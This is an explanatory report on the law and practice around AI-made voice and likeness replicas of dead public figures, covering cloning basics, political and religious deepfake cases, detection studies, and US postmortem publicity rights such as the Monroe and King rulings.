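# Governing synthetic voices and likenesses of dead public figures

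## What a digital replica of a dead person is, and which laws reach it

A digital replica is a highly realistic computer-made voice or image that is recognisable as a particular person and has them say or do something they did not. A replica of a dead person can give a speech, sing a song or endorse a product that the person never knew about. The Chinese company SenseTime had a digital clone of its founder, Tang Xiao'ou, deliver a speech months after he died. The makers of a documentary about the chef Anthony Bourdain used a synthetic copy of his voice for lines he never spoke, and did not tell their audience. Much of the law on such replicas comes from the American states and developed to protect the commercial value of entertainers. It works less well for authority figures, meaning people whose words carry weight because of a political, religious or similar office or following.

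The U.S. Copyright Office, in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), uses "digital replica" for any video, image or audio recording "digitally created or manipulated to realistically but falsely depict an individual", and treats "deepfake" as a synonym. The definition applies whether or not anyone consented, so it covers both a replica commissioned by the family and one posted by a prankster. It does not cover a chatbot that only writes in the style of a dead preacher, because the chatbot copies neither voice nor face.

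### How a voice or a face is cloned

Cloning a voice takes a recording of the person and a new script. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes how a program called a speaker encoder reduces the recording to a compact numerical description of the voice. A speech model already trained on other recordings combines this description with the script, and a vocoder turns the result into sound. In a related technique, voice conversion, a living performer reads the lines aloud. The software keeps the performer's words and pitch but substitutes the dead person's voice.

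Current systems need only three to ten seconds of recorded speech to clone a voice, according to *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026). In tests reported in *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026), recordings longer than about four seconds did not improve the resemblance, and those shorter than two made it much worse. The clone could also speak a language other than the one on the recording, with a small loss of likeness.

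Software can generate a talking video from speech, text and one reference picture (*AptAvatar*, 2026). A single picture doesn't show a person's talking rhythm or habitual expressions, so *Avatar V* (2026) uses whole videos. Dead public figures are easy targets for this method because so much footage of them exists. A few seconds of a private person's voicemail might be enough to clone their voice, but a president or a television preacher leaves hours of footage that also shows their manner. The heirs cannot prevent cloning by locking the recordings away, because the public already has copies.

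### Publicity, privacy, defamation and copyright

The right of publicity is a legal right to control the use, mostly the commercial use, of a person's name, voice and likeness. A US federal appeals court coined the phrase in 1953, in a suit against the chewing-gum maker Topps, when it held that a person may grant someone the exclusive privilege of publishing their picture. The lawyer Melville Nimmer supplied the theory a year later. *A Right to Be Left Dead* (Bartholomew, 2024) recounts that Nimmer found privacy law a poor fit for Hollywood celebrities, who did not mind exposure but wanted economic control of it.

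Privacy law grew out of Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis's 1890 argument for a "right to be let alone". The scholar William Prosser later sorted the resulting claims into four torts, or civil wrongs, two of which could apply to a replica. Appropriation means taking someone's identity for one's own benefit, and the right of publicity grew out of it. False light means knowingly or recklessly giving the public a false and highly offensive impression of someone. Defamation is a separate claim, for false statements that damage a reputation.

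False light and defamation look ready-made for a fabricated sermon or confession, but in American law both normally end at death. Courts reason that the dead have no feelings to hurt and, as one judge wrote, "no extant reputation to injure". Behind this stands an old common-law maxim that a personal action dies with the person. English law has the same root: nobody can sue there for a libel on the dead, and England has no general right of publicity to fall back on. (A living person whom the false voice accuses of something can still sue on his or her own account.)

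The American rule that privacy rights end at death has more exceptions than the textbooks suggest. Allen and Rothman point out in *Postmortem Privacy* that federal rules keep a patient's health records private for fifty years after death, and that relatives have won cases over photographs of bodies. Vanessa Bryant recovered about $30 million over the taking and sharing of pictures from the crash that killed her husband, the basketball player Kobe Bryant, and their daughter. However, such claims rest on the relatives' own privacy and distress, and nearly all concern the body or the moments around the death. Allen and Rothman find the rule firmly in place for only one privacy tort, false light, which is the one a family would most want to use against a replica. A federal appeals court applying Florida law suggested that close relatives might be able to sue over an "egregious" portrayal, but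 it rejected the claim that the daughters of a captain lost at sea had brought over a film about him.

Relatives can also sue for intentional infliction of emotional distress, and Bartholomew thinks this claim is adequate against the cruellest replicas. The claim requires outrageous conduct, and he accepts that distress becomes harder to prove as the years pass. It is therefore of little use to the family of a president who died sixty years ago.

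Copyright lasts beyond the author's death, but it protects works, such as a recording of a speech or a film of a concert, rather than people. Nobody can hold copyright in a voice. A new performance built from old ones may therefore not infringe, though a close remake of an existing film scene might. The copyright owner is often a studio, record label or broadcaster, so the only party with a claim may be a company that doesn't object to the replica.

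The right of publicity survives death in many American states because courts and legislatures there came to treat it as property, which heirs can inherit, rather than as protection for a person's feelings. The turning point was 1977, when the Supreme Court compared the right to copyrights and patents in a case about a broadcaster that had shown a human cannonball's act without permission. Elvis Presley died that summer, and a fight followed over who would profit from his identity. In 1980 a federal appeals court refused to recognise an inheritable right in his identity under Tennessee common law, partly because it thought the right resembled the one against defamation. Twenty years later the same court deferred to "the weight of authority" and accepted that the right was property. By 2024 the Copyright Office counted 27 states with a postmortem right, which protects a person's voice or likeness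 for a set term after death.

### Three interests that a replica can injure

Complaints about replicas of the dead tend to mix the heirs' interest in income and control, the dead person's dignity and wishes, and the audience's interest in not being deceived. These should be considered separately because death affects them differently. In Bartholomew's account, dignity rights mostly end when the person dies, while consumer protection continues in full. Property rights usually pass to heirs, though the law sometimes limits the inheritance.

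The heirs' financial stake can be large. The buyer of David Bowie's back catalogue paid $344 million, and a large part of the attraction was an official Instagram account that had grown to 1.9 million followers after his death. Control also includes the power to refuse permission. The right holder, meaning whoever owns or controls the postmortem right, may be a company that bought it rather than an heir. Allen and Rothman object that present law encourages unrelated firms to build up portfolios of dead celebrities' rights.

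The dead person may have wanted otherwise. Robin Williams barred the use of his name, voice and likeness for twenty-five years after his death. Philosophers dispute whether anyone can wrong the dead, and Allen and Rothman prefer to base the case for respecting such wishes on the interests of the living, who have reason to care now about what others will do with their voices later. *Beloved Afterlives* (2026) discusses a proposal to let people leave an enforceable "do not bot me" clause, but stresses that even clear consent settles little. Michael Bommer authorised an AI version of himself before he died, but its later output depended on his spouse, the provider and models that could change.

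Most people leave no instructions for a digital replica, so someone else has to guess what they would have wanted. After a driver shot Christopher Pelkey dead in Arizona in 2021, his family made an avatar of him to address the judge at the killer's sentencing. His sister, Stacey Wales, said she left out anything she was not certain he would have said, including forgiveness of the killer (O'Grady, 2026, *‘Digital resurrection’ leaves legal, moral questions to the living*). Yet *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (Spitale and Germani, 2025) describes the avatar as speaking "forgiving words". Even with that care, Wales could not control how people understood the avatar. A campaign team that writes lines for a dead president is unlikely to have more control, and may not be trying to stay faithful to what the president would have said.

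Death does not weaken the audience's interest, because the audience is still alive. In a case over unauthorised Bob Marley merchandise, the court held that his death did not bar a claim under federal trademark law, which depended on whether buyers were likely to be confused. But only the estate or a business with a commercial injury has standing, the legal entitlement to bring such a claim. Confused buyers cannot sue under trademark law, and neither can a congregation that believes a false sermon.

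A replica can also sway people who know what it is. The judge in the Pelkey case knew he was watching an AI video and said he "loved that AI". He imposed a sentence of ten and a half years, more than the prosecution had asked for. In September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals overturned the sentence, holding that the trial court had made a "fundamental error" in allowing the video and relying on it.

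### Why the law mostly protects income

The law protects the heirs' income much better than the other interests. *From Merchandise to Movies* (Sheffner, 2026) describes a right of publicity that traditionally covered billboards, coffee mugs and advertising jingles, but not films, songs, satire or political argument. Some newer state laws also cover expressive works, such as films, songs, books and broadcasts. Sheffner attributes these laws to alarm about deepfakes and to lobbying by the recording industry and by representatives of actors and singers. He is uneasy about the trend, but he has a stake in it as a lawyer for the Motion Picture Association, whose members make the films that such laws could restrict.

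Still, his account of who has pushed for these laws is easy to believe. New York's replica provision, for example, covered people who had acted, sung, danced or played an instrument for a living. In November 2026 Bryan Lourd, the head of the talent agency CAA, called on Congress to pass the NO FAKES Act, the pending federal bill on replicas (Galindo 2026, *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act*). Kate Winslet, Cate Blanchett and Ian McKellen signed an open letter asking for "personality rights", according to TechRadar's *Hollywood actors demand 'urgent' AI deepfake action*. Dead politicians seldom have agents to press their case. MultiState's *Digital Replica Legislation in 2026 Expands Right of Publicity* reports that state bills in 2026 have mainly widened the right of publicity, and that several would extend postmortem terms from ten or twenty years to as many as a hundred.

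The heirs of an authority figure are therefore at a disadvantage. Their relative may never have sold an endorsement, which makes commercial value harder to show. The replica may also be used to make a political argument rather than to sell something, and the First Amendment, the US constitutional guarantee of free expression, protects political argument most strongly. The organisations guarding Martin Luther King Jr.'s legacy did persuade Georgia's supreme court to recognise a postmortem right in 1982, but that case concerned a commercial use, a company's sale of plastic busts of him.

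There is a respectable case for leaving the law roughly as it is, because the public has to be free to revise its opinion of the dead, "from presidents to pop stars" in Bartholomew's phrase, and a family or party with a veto over every depiction of a former leader would be a censor. This is a good argument for protecting biography, criticism and satire, but a much weaker one for protecting a fabricated recording that its maker passes off as real. Allen and Rothman think the present law has its priorities backwards, and would protect everyone, famous or not, to help survivors limit commercial use of the dead. The Copyright Office has recommended a federal right for all individuals that would extend beyond commercial uses, with any protection after death limited in time.

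### The order of questions

Anyone who wants to challenge a replica, or to make one lawfully, needs to answer six questions. Taking them in order saves effort, because a complainant who finds that no right survived the person's death can skip the questions about use and consent and turn to other laws.

1. **What did someone make?** The recording may be genuine, edited or wholly synthetic, and people may or may not take it for real.
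2. **Whose right is it?** The answer often turns on the dead person's domicile, the place that was legally his or her permanent home, and on who has inherited or bought the right since.
3. **Which use is it?** An advertisement, a feature film and a campaign message can get three different answers under one statute.
4. **What consent exists?** Someone with authority must have given it, and it must cover these words in this setting.
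5. **What other law applies?** Election, fraud and labelling rules may help where no right holder can act or none will.
6. **What will get it removed?** A company may take a replica down under its own policy, as OpenAI did when it paused videos of King after his estate complained.

In practice many families will begin with the platform, since a removal request can succeed before anyone has worked out who holds the right.

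## Establishing what was made and whether people are deceived

Anyone who objects to a replica should save a copy before complaining, because the person who posted it can delete it or rewrite the caption. If the platform allows downloads, the copy should be the file itself, since a screen recording loses any data attached to the file. The complainant should also note the web address, account name, caption, date and view count. Fact-checkers often save the post to a public web archive as well, which gives them a dated copy made by a third party.

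### Tracing the maker and the first upload

An heir often sees a copy of a copy rather than the original post. In October 2026 an X account shared a video of the philanthropist Susan Dell dancing, with the words "this isn't AI". The same video had appeared on Instagram twelve days earlier with AI disclaimers, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE Video of Susan Dell Dancing Was AI-Generated* (2026). The deception came with the repost, so a complaint about it would have to name the X account.

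An image search on a few frames can find the footage used to make a fake. After a gunman killed the American conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, a video spread on Facebook in which he seemed to say that he had recorded it "knowing this day might come". Atkinson (2025), in *Posthumous Charlie Kirk video is an AI-generated fake*, traced the opening to a real clip about the murder of a Ukrainian refugee, which Kirk had posted hours before he died. Kirk's lips did not match the new words, and the message had not appeared on his verified accounts or his wife's. Finding the source footage can also help identify its copyright owner, who is a second possible complainant.

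The earliest copy is usually also the best evidence of how the audio was made. An academic whom Atkinson consulted said that compression by social media sites usually removes the clues to a clip's authenticity.

The complainant should next check for a provenance mark, which is a label, watermark or signed metadata showing that AI made or altered the file. A fact-checker ran a viral clip of a bear rescue through OpenAI's Verify tool and found a SynthID watermark that tied the clip to OpenAI's tools (Lead Stories, *FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub*, 2026). A missing mark proves little, because scammers can move to services that add no watermark (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, 2025). The complainant should also write down where any label appeared, because a caption disappears when someone reposts the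 clip, while a spoken disclosure may survive.

Detection software is weaker evidence than it looks. Two commercial tools correctly rated the Dell video as likely to be AI-generated, at 87.5% and up to 99%. But *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine academic detectors on recent fake videos of people speaking in public, and six scored below 57 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The best scored about 70. All nine were trained on an older collection of manipulated faces, and most had done well on a test set more similar to that collection. A high detector score is therefore a reason to look for the source footage, but it doesn't replace finding it.

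### Dead leaders as campaigners

Documented replicas of dead authority figures include open tributes, political party material supported by the family, and frauds. They differ in who is speaking for the dead person and what the audience knows. Some of the most contentious videos fit none of these categories because a party made them openly but without evident approval from the family.

Indonesia's best-known example is one of these awkward cases. On 7 January 2024, five weeks before a general election, Erwin Aksa of the Golkar party posted a video of Suharto, the general who ruled the country for 32 years and died in 2008. Golkar made the video with a cloned face and voice. In the script, quoted in BenarNews' *Fake Suharto video fuels debate on AI use in Indonesian election campaign*, Suharto introduces himself as the second president and invites people to elect Golkar's candidates. *Spread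 of deepfakes in Indonesia highlights need for effective regulation* (Baharudin, 2024) reports that the video had 4.2 million views on X within five days.

Aksa said the video was meant to remind people how important their votes were. Golkar was also backing Prabowo Subianto, Suharto's former son-in-law, for president. Prabowo won, but nobody has shown that the video helped him. In response to the video, critics called it immoral to use a dead man's face for propaganda, and activists asked the election commission to regulate AI in campaigns. Chen, in *AI 'resurrects' long dead dictator in murky new era of deepfake electioneering*, quotes a retired officer who had found the video "disarming". He did not think Suharto was alive, but he feared that Suharto's ideology was becoming popular again.

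Parties in the southern Indian state of Tamil Nadu have repeatedly used synthetic voices or likenesses of dead leaders. On 24 February 2024, the anniversary of J. Jayalalithaa's birth, the AIADMK, then in opposition, released a message in her cloned voice. Jayalalithaa, a film actress turned chief minister, had led the party and died in 2016. Deccan Herald reported that the message recalled her government's welfare schemes, repeated her catchphrase and asked people to support her successor as party leader. According to Etemaad Daily, the script also had her thank "this technology" for the chance to speak. As a disclosure, that line is harder to remove than a caption, but a listener who hears only an excerpt will miss it.

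The rival DMK did the same with M. Karunanidhi, a former chief minister who died in 2018. Videos showed him in his trademark dark glasses, praising his son, M.K. Stalin, who was then chief minister (The Star, *Ghost in the machine*, 2024). The Federal reports that at the party's 75th anniversary, the organisers placed an empty chair beside Stalin's and projected Karunanidhi giving a speech. Muonium, a Chennai company, made several of these videos. Its founder says in The Nation Thailand's *Deepfake videos and images grow ahead of Indian polls, stirring unease* that such a video used to take a visual effects specialist three days. A DMK spokesman says in the same article that the party wanted the novelty "to draw crowds".

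The Karunanidhi replica is the clearest case of party use with an heir's support, since his son led the party and sat beside the projection. But the replica praised the son, so his approval shows that the family had no objection and is poor evidence of what Karunanidhi would have said. Index on Censorship describes another video, in which the late politician H. Vasanthakumar backed his son four days before India's 2024 election began. The son stood to gain, but that does not prove he commissioned the video, so a complainant needs to identify the maker before assuming that the family agreed.

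In September 2025 the TVK, a new party led by the film star Vijay, turned the method against the DMK, which it wanted to unseat. It released an AI video in which C.N. Annadurai, who founded the DMK and died in 1969, criticised the DMK and endorsed Vijay. A DMK spokesman called it a "cheap tactic" (NDTV's *DMK's Annadurai 'Endorses' Vijay In AI Video, DMK Says 'Cheap Tactic'*), and within two days the DMK responded with an AI video of its own. Vijay was chief minister by September 2026, though there is no evidence that the Annadurai video contributed. By then fraudsters were using deepfakes of Vijay to offer fake financial aid (OECD's *AI Deepfake Video Impersonates Tamil Nadu Chief Minister in Financial Scam*, 2026).

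### Tributes and frauds after a sudden death

Many kinds of replica appear in the first weeks after a famous person dies. On the weekend after Charlie Kirk's killing, at least three large American churches played about a minute of audio in his cloned voice, urging listeners to "pick up your cross, and get back in the fight". The congregation at Prestonwood Baptist Church in Texas gave it a standing ovation. The pastors at all three churches made clear that AI had generated the clip, according to Religion News Service's *Charlie Kirk's AI resurrection ushers in a new era of digital grief*.

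Listeners who were told that the voice was artificial could still take the message for Kirk's own view. The text was apparently a chatbot's answer to the question of what Kirk would say about his own death, yet the Prestonwood pastor, Jack Graham, introduced it by inviting people to "hear what Charlie is saying". By his own account in the Dallas Observer, Graham had first heard the clip only shortly before the service, which left little time to find out who had written the text. Particle News' *AI 'Charlie Kirk' Clip Travels From TikTok to Megachurch Pulpits* credits the website Gizmodo with tracing the clip to a TikTok user called NioScript.

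Other Kirk videos looked like tributes but made political points. In one, he wears angel wings and speaks from heaven about the bond between America and Israel, a subject that divided conservatives and on which he had reportedly been trying to mediate. Nobody would mistake the scene for a real recording, but viewers might believe the opinion was his. The Facebook video Atkinson examined was a straightforward fraud, because the people sharing it presented it as a real message Kirk had left behind.

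After Pope Francis died on 21 April 2025, AI-made homages and fake film trailers appeared, along with conspiracy theories (EBU Spotlight's *Satanic Vatican conspiracy theories debunked as AI fakes see pope meeting Jesus*). One video on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube showed him playing "Ave Maria" on the guitar. Another, posted as authentic a week after his death, recreated his last Easter appearance but gave him an extra hand. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Pope Francis With 'Three Hands'* (2025) established this by comparing the video with the real footage. Some AI images of the pope came with links to scam websites, according to research cited in NDTV's *Pope Francis' Death Triggers Surge Of Disinformation He Fought Against*. These fakes mostly changed what people saw him do. None was a cloned sermon on a disputed doctrine, which would be a more serious matter for the Church.

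Some of the deception after Pope Francis's death did not involve AI. An American influencer presented real footage of Francis from 2023 as his "last public address", a claim debunked in a fact-check carried by B2BLocal. A law on digital replicas does not cover a genuine recording with a false date, so a complainant who does not look for the original may bring the wrong claim.

### Leaders killed in war

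When a leader is reported killed in a war, people may not know at first whether the report is true. An airstrike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February 2026, and state media confirmed his death on 1 March. On the day he died, an X user posted a speech by him, claiming that it was new and proved he was alive. Payne (2026), in *Iranian Supreme Leader Ayatollah Ali Khamenei Did NOT Address The World*, identified it as a speech that Iranian television had broadcast on 11 February.

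A fabricated image of Ali Khamenei's body under rubble travelled further than most corrections could. Individual posts of it drew 4.8 million and 4.6 million views, according to IntelliNews' *Viral image of Khamenei in rubble found to be AI-generated*. Some of the people sharing it were mourners praising his sacrifice, so the misinformation also served as a tribute. An AI video of his successor, Mojtaba Khamenei, seems to have been made by putting a new face on old recordings of Ali Khamenei (IBTimes UK's *The Truth About the 'Viral' Mojtaba Khamenei Nuclear Video*). In these cases the deception came from old footage and invented pictures, not from a cloned voice issuing new orders as a dead leader.

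### How well people detect clones

A complainant will want to argue that the public cannot tell real from synthetic. Experiments largely support this for unfamiliar voices. Barrington and colleagues cloned the voices of 220 people with a commercial service that costs as little as $5 a month. One group of listeners heard two clips and decided whether the same person was speaking, and another heard single clips and decided whether each was real or AI-generated. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, asked listeners whether 40 human voices and their clones were real or AI-generated, then repeated the test with cruder synthetic voices mixed in. Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, used the voices of 100 contemporary celebrities. Shykula and colleagues tested silent five-second videos of people speaking in public.

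| Study | Participants | Question | Fakes accepted | Genuine clips accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 304 | Same person? | 83% (median) | 100% (median) |
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | Real voice? | 39% | 67% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones only | 50 | Human voice? | 58% | 62% |
| Lavan and colleagues, with cruder voices added | 50 | Human voice? | 70% | 72% |
| Tang and Groh | 1,290 | Same person? | 59% | 69% |
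| Shykula and colleagues | 232 sessions | Real video? | 47% | 76% |

The last two columns of each row are most useful when compared, because suspicious participants reject genuine clips along with fakes. In both of Lavan and colleagues' tests, the difference between clones and human voices was not statistically significant. Tang and Groh's listeners often thought a clone and its source were different people, but they also thought so in 31% of cases where both recordings were real.

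The last column also matters for heirs. When asked whether a clip was real, participants wrongly rejected between a quarter and nearly two fifths of the genuine ones. A daughter who is sure that a recording is not her father may be right, but her certainty is not proof, and the recording could be a private one she never heard. She could also mistake a fake for a genuine recording. *The Voiceprint Fallacy*, a 2026 review, warns that a voice can sound convincingly like someone without having come from that person.

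Most of these tests poorly represent fakes of a president or a preacher. The clips lasted seconds, and Barrington and colleagues found that people did better with longer and unscripted speech. Lavan and colleagues removed breaths and background noise from every recording, including the human ones, which took away some of the differences a listener might have used. Many of the fake videos in *DF26* were generated from written descriptions of a scene, so they tested whether a stranger at a lectern looked real rather than whether a known leader looked like himself. On the other hand, participants judging whether clips were real knew that some were fake. People scrolling through a feed pay less attention, and Barrington and colleagues expect them to be easier to fool.

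Familiarity is the biggest gap. Even with celebrities, Tang and Groh's listeners failed to name the speaker in 78% of judgments. The evidence on people who do know the speaker conflicts:

- Barrington and colleagues cite an earlier large study in which people told fabricated political speeches from real ones at least 80% of the time. They note that most listeners know such speakers and their cadences well.
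- In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026), people who heard a clone of someone they knew often recognised the person but remarked on how the voice differed.
- *You Can't Spot a Deepfake* (2026) reports the opposite for video. Participants were right about only 23% of the harder fakes of familiar people, and did worse with well-known celebrities than with lesser-known ones.

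The participants in that last study were also better at recognising genuine videos of familiar people, which suggests that a known face simply made them more inclined to answer "real". Improved software may also explain some of the conflict. A leader's followers may not notice a fake, even if they have listened to the leader for years.

Whether voters believe a deepfake seems to depend partly on their political loyalties. *Deepfakes and Selective Belief* (Muhtadi and Wihardja, 2024) reports on face-to-face interviews around Indonesia's 2024 campaign, in which 2,020 voters were shown two deepfakes of living politicians. One, in which a party leader scolded the presidential candidate Anies Baswedan, was believed by 17.6%, and the other, of Prabowo giving a speech in Arabic, by 28.2%. Voters who leaned towards Anies were less likely to believe the clip that embarrassed him. The survey did not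 test the Suharto video, but its results suggest that a dead leader's admirers might resist a fake that shames him and accept one that flatters their side.

### Whether death makes a replica more believable

No published experiment seems to have compared clones of dead people with clones of living ones. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, a 2026 study of how people detect deepfakes, included the well-known fake of President Nixon announcing that the Apollo 11 mission had failed, alongside fakes of people such as Mark Zuckerberg and Tom Cruise. With a single clip, researchers cannot separate the effect of Nixon's death from the clip's other features, so whether death makes a difference has to be argued from cases.

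Death makes some deceptions harder. Suharto died in 2008, so he could not have endorsed a party in 2024, and The Conversation counted the video of him among those that are fairly easy to debunk. The same goes for Annadurai, who had been dead for more than half a century.

However, a dead person cannot deny having said something. In May 2025 someone posted a 36-minute deepfake of Francis's living successor, Leo XIV, praising the military ruler of Burkina Faso. Vatican News warned people in several languages and told them to check the Vatican website, which holds all of his speeches as pope (Catholic News Service's *Vatican Warns about Fake Pope Quotes and Videos* (2025)). An institution with a complete archive can do much the same for a dead pope, but a family with boxes of unsorted tapes has no complete record to point people to.

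A dead person's inability to deny a fake probably matters less than it first appears, because denials do not work very well for the living either. In 2025, a deepfake of Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, announcing new car regulations drew millions of views. Influential accounts kept repeating its claims even though it carried an AI label, fact-checkers debunked it and it was eventually taken down (DFRLab, *Deepfake video of Canadian Prime Minister reaches millions on TikTok, X*, 2025).

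A more serious problem is that real recordings do surface after a death. Two weeks after an Israeli strike killed Hassan Nasrallah in September 2024, Hezbollah broadcast audio of him that it said came from an earlier military exercise (LBCI's *Hezbollah airs audio recording from assassinated leader Hassan Nasrallah*). The news outlet NewsX took the recording as a reason to doubt that he was dead. Supporters who have heard one authentic posthumous message have little reason to reject the next. The fake Kirk video, which opened with "If you're seeing this", relied on people expecting such messages.

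The credibility of a replica depends heavily on when the person is supposed to have spoken. Once a death is confirmed, people won't believe a message presented as new, but they may believe a recording presented as newly found. The risk of deception is probably greatest soon after the death, and for people who left many unreleased recordings. An experiment could test whether the supposed date matters by playing the same voice clone to two groups, telling one that it was a lost recording and the other that it was a new message.

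Until someone runs it, a complainant has to collect evidence about the particular audience. The best place to start is the replies under the post, which belong in the saved copy because they disappear if the post does. Comments such as "when did he record this?" show that people took the clip for a real recording. Comments about what the person "would have wanted" show that people know the voice is fake but accept the words as faithful. Any sign that viewers thought the family or party had approved the clip is also worth saving, since a trademark claim may depend on that kind of confusion.

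## Finding out whether a right survives death and who holds it in US states

The first step is to establish the dead person's domicile, because American courts usually apply that state's law to decide whether any right survived. A person can have only one domicile at a time, and it depends on intention as well as address. A senator who spent thirty years in Washington may still have been domiciled in Georgia if that remained the senator's permanent home.

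*N.Y. Civil Rights Law Section 50-F* protects only people who were domiciled in New York when they died. California's statute has no such wording, but California courts reach the same result through a general rule for deciding which jurisdiction's law applies, according to the law professor Ochoa in *New York's New Post-Mortem Right of Publicity Law Comes Into Effect*. In 2002 a federal appeals court applied that rule to merchandise showing Diana, Princess of Wales, and her estate lost because English law gave it no postmortem right.

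Both states also limit liability to acts within their borders. The heirs of a Californian may have no claim over a poster sold only in New York, because New York does not protect Californians and California's statute does not cover New York sales. A replica posted online is less likely to fall outside both laws, although lawyers can dispute where an upload happens.

### The date of death

New York's law covers only people who died on or after 29 May 2021, the day it took effect, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) pointed out. The cut-off is easy to miss because it is in a section of the 2020 act that the legislature never added to the code. Ochoa believes it was one of the concessions made to get film studios to accept the law. He had signed statements, drafted by the studios' association, against earlier versions of the bill.

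A December 2025 amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8391* (2025), rewrote the provision on digital replicas but did not change the cut-off. For people who died before the cut-off, the old position still applies, which Herrick's *New York Enacts New Post-Mortem Publicity Rights Law* describes as complete freedom to use a dead New Yorker's persona commercially. The heirs of Malcolm X, who lived in New York and died there in 1965, therefore have no claim under this law.

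California chose the opposite rule and made the right retroactive, so it covers people who died before the state created it in 1985. The California Legislature's *California AB 1836* (2024) contains the full text of the state's postmortem statute.

### How Marilyn Monroe's estate lost its claim

Marilyn Monroe died in August 1962 at the Los Angeles house she had bought that year. She still kept a staffed apartment in New York. Her will left most of the remainder of her estate to her acting coach, Lee Strasberg, and the other quarter to her psychiatrist. By 2001 those shares had passed to Strasberg's widow, Anna, and to a children's therapy centre in London, which held them through a company, Marilyn Monroe LLC.

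The Ninth Circuit's *Milton H. Greene Archives, Inc. v. Marilyn Monroe LLC* (2012) says that in the 1960s Monroe's executor, wanting to avoid California taxes, sent California sworn statements from her friends, secretary and housekeeper that New York was her permanent home. California accepted this, and the estate paid the state $777.63 in inheritance tax. Anna Strasberg also relied on Monroe's New York domicile in 1992, when a woman who said she was Monroe's daughter sued for half the estate.

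In 2005 the company sued two businesses that sold photographs of Monroe. The trial court ruled against it in May 2007, because no inheritable right of publicity had existed in 1962 and a will cannot give away property that does not yet exist. Within four months, California's legislature overrode that reasoning by declaring that the right had existed at the death of anyone who died before 1985, and that it could pass under a clause in an old will that gives away any remaining property. This meant the company could win, but only if Monroe had been a Californian.

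The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, would not let the company claiming Marilyn Monroe's publicity rights argue that she was domiciled in California when she died. Under a doctrine called judicial estoppel, someone who has persuaded one tribunal of a fact may not profit later by asserting the opposite. Her executors had maintained for forty years that she was domiciled in New York, and their statements bound the company because they had spoken for the estate's beneficiaries. New York had no postmortem right, so Monroe's right ended when she died. A claim under Indiana's statute also failed, because Indiana's courts would have looked to New York law to determine what her estate contained. *Marilyn Monroe's Image is Cast Into the Public Domain* (Ochoa, 2012) notes that she earned her estate $27 million in 2011, the third-highest total on the Forbes list of dead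 celebrities.

Her executor's old tax papers were enough to defeat the claim to Monroe's rights, without a trial on where she had meant to live. An heir should read the probate file and tax returns before deciding which state's law to rely on. This is especially important for the heirs of politicians, who often have one home in a capital and another where their voters live.

### Commercial value

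California and New York both protect a dead person's name, voice or likeness only if it had commercial value at death or because of it, even if the person never used it to sell anything. California's *AB 585* (2010) added value arising from death. Fennimore's *Reconciling California's Pre, Post, and Per Mortem Rights of Publicity* traces the change to anti-war T-shirts that named American soldiers killed in Iraq, whose names had no market value until they died.

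An assassinated politician could qualify in the same way. The test is harder to meet for the family of a retired legislator whose voice nobody would have paid to use in the year of death, but which becomes useful to a campaign thirty years later. Texas law is more favourable to that family because it also counts value that arises after death. Good evidence of value at death would include income from books and lectures, sales of recordings, and licence requests from around that time.

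New York also limits its right over digital replicas to deceased performers, which excludes most politicians and clergy. A 2025 amendment added a requirement that the performer have had commercial value. Rothman (2024), in *California Considers a Digital Replica Law for the Dead*, would drop the commercial-value test altogether.

### Martin Luther King Jr. and the plastic busts

Some courts used to hold that the right survived death only if the person had exploited their fame while alive. The Supreme Court of Georgia's *ML King, Jr. Center v. Am. Heritage Prod* (1982), which concerned the minister Martin Luther King Jr., did the most to discredit this requirement. It remains the most important American ruling on the likeness of a dead authority figure.

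In 1980 James E. Bolen wanted to sell a plastic bust of Martin Luther King Jr. He asked the Martin Luther King, Jr. Center for Social Change to take part, and it refused. He went ahead anyway, advertising in *Ebony* magazine and in a brochure inserted in 80,000 newspapers, and sold about 200 busts. The advertisements called the bust "an exclusive memorial" and promised a contribution to the Center, which came to 90 cents of the $29.95 price.

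The Center sued on December 31, 1980, together with King's widow, Coretta Scott King, the administrator of his estate, and Motown, which held copyrights in some of his speeches. The trial judge barred the sellers from using the copyrighted material, and they agreed to stop using the Center's name. But the judge let them keep selling busts because King had not commercially exploited his likeness during his life. The only evidence of such exploitation was his sister's statement about speaking fees and similar income, and the sale of some copyrights to Motown.

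On appeal, the federal judges found no clear Georgia law on the point and sent four questions to the state's highest court. They asked whether Georgia recognised a right of publicity separate from privacy, whether it survived death, whether the owner had to have exploited it while alive for it to survive, and what would count as exploitation.

The Georgia justices answered yes to the first two questions. The state had recognised a right of privacy since 1905, and a lower court had since upheld claims by an exotic dancer and by an actress from *Gone With the Wind* over unauthorised use of their pictures. The justices knew of no reason to give a leader in religion and civil rights less protection than these performers. They also reasoned that a right ending at death would be worth less during life, because an early death could wipe out what a licensee had paid for. They found that people who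 wanted to profit from a dead celebrity without permission had not shown why the money should go to them.

The justices answered no to the third question. They traced the exploitation requirement to a New York ruling about a novel and film on Agatha Christie's eleven-day disappearance, and found that the judge in that case had not needed it to reach his decision. They also reasoned that the law would put "a premium on exploitation" if only people who sold their faces for "bubble gum cards, posters and tee shirts" could leave the right to their heirs. A minister may turn down such deals because they would damage his ministry, and the justices did not think his refusal should leave strangers free to make the same deals after he died. They held that he deserved protection "just as much if not more" than someone who had accepted them, which made the fourth question irrelevant.

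This reasoning greatly helps the family of a preacher or campaigner, but the justices said they were dealing with public figures who were neither entertainers nor public officials, so the heirs of a former president from Georgia, such as Jimmy Carter, would have to persuade a court to extend the ruling. The case also concerned use for the seller's financial gain, and the sellers had raised no free-speech defence.

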